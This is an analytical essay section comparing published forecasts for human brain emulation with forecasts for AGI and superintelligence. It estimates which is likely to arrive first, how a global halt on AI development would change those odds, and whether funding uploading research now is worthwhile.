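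Parallel experiments could save time without any new AI. A laboratory could stimulate a million dishes of neurons at once if it didn't need the results from one dish to decide what to do with the next. It could also start a new batch of neurons every week. Researchers with a new idea could then use mature cells immediately instead of waiting one to three months, unless they needed a type of neuron the laboratory hadn't grown before. The memo's schedule doesn't account for this.

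Robots would make it easier to scan a whole human brain. Each block of tissue needs roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work, so a one-year scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 people. Robots using narrow AI could do much of this work day and night, although developing them might cost as much as paying the people. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one participant said advanced robotics would likely be a "major gamechanger" and wanted AI agents to design new equipment and tests as well as carry out routine work. Doing all of this would probably require AGI.

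Researchers could also start some of the slow work before AGI arrives. The organiser of the same discussion suggested that the tasks AI can't easily speed up are the ones most worth starting early. But the memo's rough guess is that ten years of work by the whole field, costing about $600 million, would shorten the schedule after AGI by only two months. AI would redo most of the thinking, and data collected early might not include the right molecules.

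Molecular simulation could save more time than robots or parallel experiments, because it might replace most of the experiments on neurons. An AI can choose which physical experiments to run, but it can't shorten each one much. With simulations, it could reduce both the number it needs and the computation each one takes. Current methods track every molecule in tiny time steps. If a neuron's rules depend on only a few overall quantities, such as the amount of an active protein, a better method could skip nearly all of that computation.

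Narrow AI could help by learning to imitate a detailed simulation with less computation. A superintelligence would be most likely to do much better than people or AGI at the harder task of deciding what a simulation can safely leave out. It would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the result. Without a superintelligence, researchers would have to learn more of the rules from neurons in dishes, which would take longer but use existing methods.

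## When uploading would arrive on each view

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the late 2030s to 2125. They are hard to compare because some are for uploading a particular person and others are for any working model of a human brain. Only some of the forecasters assume AI will help.

### Dates from trends and plans

Kurzweil gives the earliest date for uploading, the late 2030s. He reached it by extending exponential trends in technology, and it depends on AI. In 2005 he predicted the Singularity for 2045, and *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (Nautilus, 2024) reports that he now expects it in the 2040s. He expects people to rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. His dates have hardly changed in 20 years, except that he now expects nanobots a decade later.

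davidad's "before 2040", from *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, dates from 2023. It assumes unlimited funding but not AGI. An earlier forecast of his was too optimistic. In 2011, when he was planning to study living worms by switching their neurons on with light, he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). The failed forecast may partly reflect how few people worked on the worm.

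Some accounts credit the 2008 roadmap with a median date of 2064. The roadmap mainly estimated when computers would be fast enough, and concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model of neurons' electrical behaviour is detailed enough. The 2064 figure comes from a later paper: Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, the program chose at random:

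- how much detail an emulation needs
- how much a project can spend on computing, from $1 million to $1 billion
- how quickly computers improve
- when serious work on scanning begins, at some point in the following 30 years
- how long the scanning and the neuroscience take

A simulated future produced an emulation once the computers, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the futures where this happened, half had an emulation by 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent of these dates were before 2040. In a fifth of all the simulated futures, computers never became fast enough.

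The result depends heavily on the future cost of computing. Earlier versions of the model used older data and gave a median of 2059. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that those versions assumed computing costs would approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. But when Sandberg removed the minimum and extended the long-run trend instead, the median moved to 2115, because that trend is slower than the progress after 2000. Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

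Sandberg's guess about computing now looks wrong. Computers were the last thing to be ready in 56 per cent of his simulated futures, but AI companies already own enough chips to run a human emulation, unless it needs molecular detail. Uploading tended to arrive earlier in the futures where neuroscience or scanning came last, so correcting the guess would probably make the median date earlier. The date would then depend mostly on neuroscience, which Sandberg found hardest to estimate. He also pointed out that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, success could come suddenly, after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

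Max Schons bases the estimates in his Asimov Press essay on cost trends and discussions with more than 50 researchers. If scientists first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the late 2090s. The cost could easily be ten times higher. He also estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with current equipment, so his budget depends on prices falling.

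Schons also forecasts a generic human brain, built from many people's data, and he considers copying a particular person more speculative. On his view, an upload would come later than the late 2040s, even if everything went well.

Other researchers give looser estimates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human emulation a few decades away. Isaak Freeman, a former doctoral student at MIT, thinks an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme would take 10 to 25 years and cost $5 billion to $50 billion, according to Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?* The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years. If that is right, davidad's date would leave almost no time between the mouse map and the first human upload.

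### Surveys and prediction markets

Neuroscientists as a group expect emulation to take much longer. A 2025 survey, *What are memories made of?*, asked them when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2125. For a human, the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human median is approximate. They also weren't told whether to assume AGI would help.

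People who work on preserving bodies for future revival are more hopeful, but a survey of them gives no date for emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, questioned 22 of them between April and June 2025. On average, they gave emulation a 62 per cent chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025, compared with 53 per cent for rebuilding the brain molecule by molecule and 23 per cent for repairing its cells. About two-thirds expected emulation to work first. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose this field are probably more optimistic about it than other scientists.

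In *Futures with Digital Minds*, another 2025 survey, 67 experts gave a median 50 per cent chance of digital minds by 2050, and 89 per cent of them judged digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI. The survey counts any computer system capable of subjective experience as a digital mind, including a conscious chatbot, and the experts thought the first would probably be a machine-learning system. The 2050 date is therefore weak evidence about when anyone will upload a person.

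The survey does bear on whether conscious uploads would arrive before AGI, because a conscious upload would count as a digital mind. Anyone who thinks digital minds are unlikely before AGI should think the same of conscious uploads. According to the survey report, the 89 per cent may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are even more certain that AGI will come first. In October 2025 they gave a 1 per cent chance that uploading would come before AGI (Metaculus, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). On a separate question, 173 forecasters put the first full human brain emulation in November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207 (Metaculus, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019).

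Hardly any forecasts explicitly rule out help from AGI. One exception is a play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, which stood at 38 per cent. It is weak evidence because very few people bet on it, and an emulation could satisfy its terms without having any particular person's memories.

| Forecast | Made in | What it predicts | Date | Assumes AGI? |
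|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | By 2011 | Uploading | Late 2030s | Yes |
| davidad | 2023 | Uploading, with unlimited funding | Before 2040 | No |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | No |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever happens | 2064 | No |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Human emulation | 2073 | Not specified |
| *What are memories made of?* | 2025 | Human emulation | 2125 | Not specified |
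| *Futures with Digital Minds* | 2025 | Any conscious computer system | 2050 | Not specified |

### When AGI and superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts for AI also vary, but most are earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before.

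More recent forecasts, several of which Lee (2026) compares in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, differ even more. The LEAP expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could check that prediction.

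Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, the team member with the earliest forecast gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Such a system need not be superintelligent at neuroscience, but they expect it to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligence itself could arrive as soon as 2027.

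Recent forecasting errors favour the earlier dates for superintelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most, and some of them are on the LEAP panel. AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Emulation forecasts seem to have been too early, as davidad's was for the worm and Kurzweil's was for nanobots. Correcting for both kinds of error makes it more likely that superintelligence will arrive before uploading.

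If AI does the work, the date of the first upload depends mainly on when AGI arrives. The April 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition puts uploading several years after AGI, which means roughly the early 2030s to the mid-2050s if AGI arrives between 2027 and 2050. Amodei's view implies a longer gap, probably more than five to ten years. If superintelligence is necessary, the date depends on when superintelligence arrives.

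The Metaculus forecasts don't fit this picture well. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025 AGI forecasts like those on Metaculus had shortened to about five years, yet Metaculus users put human emulation more than 40 years after that. The users may doubt that AGI would speed up the neuroscience much, or some of the emulation forecasts may be old. Or AI may be able to design uploads long before anyone pays for one, because an hour of an upload's work would cost, by the memo's estimate, 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a skilled person's.

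### Which would come first?

A simple calculation shows how the two sets of dates combine. Suppose people working without superintelligence have the same chance of producing an upload every year, with a median of 40 years. That is close to Sandberg's date and works out at about 1.7 per cent a year. Suppose superintelligence also has a constant yearly chance, with a median of 10 years, or about 6.7 per cent a year. If *U* is the median for the upload and *S* the median for superintelligence, then:

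chance that the upload comes first = *S* / (*S* + *U*) = 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2

The chance falls to about 0.05 if the median time to superintelligence is two years, and rises to about 0.38 if the median is 24 years, in 2050.

Now suppose governments halt work on superintelligence for 30 years, while research on uploading continues at the same pace. The chance of an upload during the halt is 1 − 2^(−30/40), or 0.405. If there is no upload by then, the race begins again with the original odds:

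0.405 + (0.595 × 0.2) ≈ 0.52

A 30-year halt therefore raises the chance that people get there first from one in five to slightly better than even.

A constant yearly chance overstates the early odds of an upload. It implies a 1.7 per cent chance in the next year, although nobody has yet emulated a worm. A more realistic version would rule out an upload for the first 20 years, then use a higher yearly chance that keeps the median at 40 years. Without a halt, the upload would come first only 8 per cent of the time. With the halt, the figure is still about 53 per cent, because the halt covers all the years when an upload is ruled out.

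The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would be no closer when the halt ended than when it began. If chips and algorithms had kept improving during the halt, companies might build superintelligence almost immediately afterwards. To come first, the upload would then have to arrive during the halt, which has a 41 per cent chance with constant odds, or 29 per cent in the more realistic version.

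### Uploading during a halt

People who want both a halt and uploading research are mainly worried about AI safety. The discussion of davidad's plan presents uploading as a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making safety researchers more productive, because uploaded researchers could run faster. *Digital people could make AI safer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a similar plan, but a commenter concedes that the plan is a bad one if AGI is close. A halt would remove that problem, so some supporters want both. They would prefer uploads to a superintelligence built with machine learning, since an upload would start with human values.

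Others who want a halt think it should have no end date and that uploads wouldn't make it safe to end it. They worry that even a kind person, given superhuman abilities and millions of years of subjective time, might destroy everyone by accident. Supporters of uploading answer that a far more capable mind should also be better at avoiding mistakes, and that uploading several people would stop one person's values from dominating.

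How long the halt would have to last depends on when it begins. If it began before AGI, it would have to last decades, because human scientists would need that long to develop uploading. Governments would have to maintain it worldwide through many changes of leadership, while still allowing narrow AI such as tracing software. They would also have to monitor uploading research in case someone defied the ban by building AI with the partial emulations that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns about.

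A halt that began after AGI but before superintelligence could be much shorter, because AGI could do most of the research. The memo's author considers this the best case for emulation and assumes that building an upload would take 12 months. That estimate is probably too short, since it assumes an AI closer to superintelligence. Everyone would also have to stop improving AI systems that were already cheaper than uploads and easier to upgrade.

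The memo's author doubts that uploads would be much use during a halt anyway. The plan depends on researchers thinking faster, but uploads could run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, because tens of thousands of chips would have to exchange results for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. If the simulation's rules for neurons were slightly wrong, the uploaded researcher might also be "effectively drunk or insane".

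### Is it worth funding now?

The memo's author thinks money spent before AGI would achieve little. The field is too small to absorb a billion dollars quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years. If AGI is less than five years away, the author expects almost no benefit. The most valuable project, finding the slow neuron rules, is also the least likely to succeed without AI close to AGI.

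The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would bring an upload forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, once AGI existed. In a halt, those nine days would matter only if the halt collapsed during them. If it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and an upload takes *T* months, then arriving *d* months sooner raises the chance of finishing in time by about *d* × *h* × e^(−*hT*). This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*:

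*d* / (e × *T*) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009

So the benefit is less than 1 per cent even in the most favourable case, and the author uses 0.3 per cent as more realistic. The author then allows a 10 per cent chance that uploads would be useful for safety, a 10 per cent chance that governments could agree on a halt if they were useful, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if uploads arrived in time. Multiplying these figures together implies that spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. Spending $1 billion would reduce it by only about five in a million. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending.

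The best reply is that this calculation covers only a halt that begins after AGI. If the halt began earlier, there would be no AGI to redo the work, so research done now would keep its value. In the 30-year example, if early funding cut the median time to a human-built upload from 40 years to 30, the chance that the upload came first would rise from 52 to about 63 per cent, a far bigger gain than the memo's 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows how much money that would take, but even the memo's author thinks AI-scale spending would help.

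The field's slow growth is also a reason to start early, because a government that wanted uploads during a halt couldn't train thousands of specialists in a few months. Schons estimates that roughly $100 million could pay for the data needed to emulate a small animal, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, and that a good model could be ready in three to eight years. If the project failed, governments would have learned cheaply that they shouldn't plan a halt around uploading. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even a three-year project would finish too late to influence the decision.
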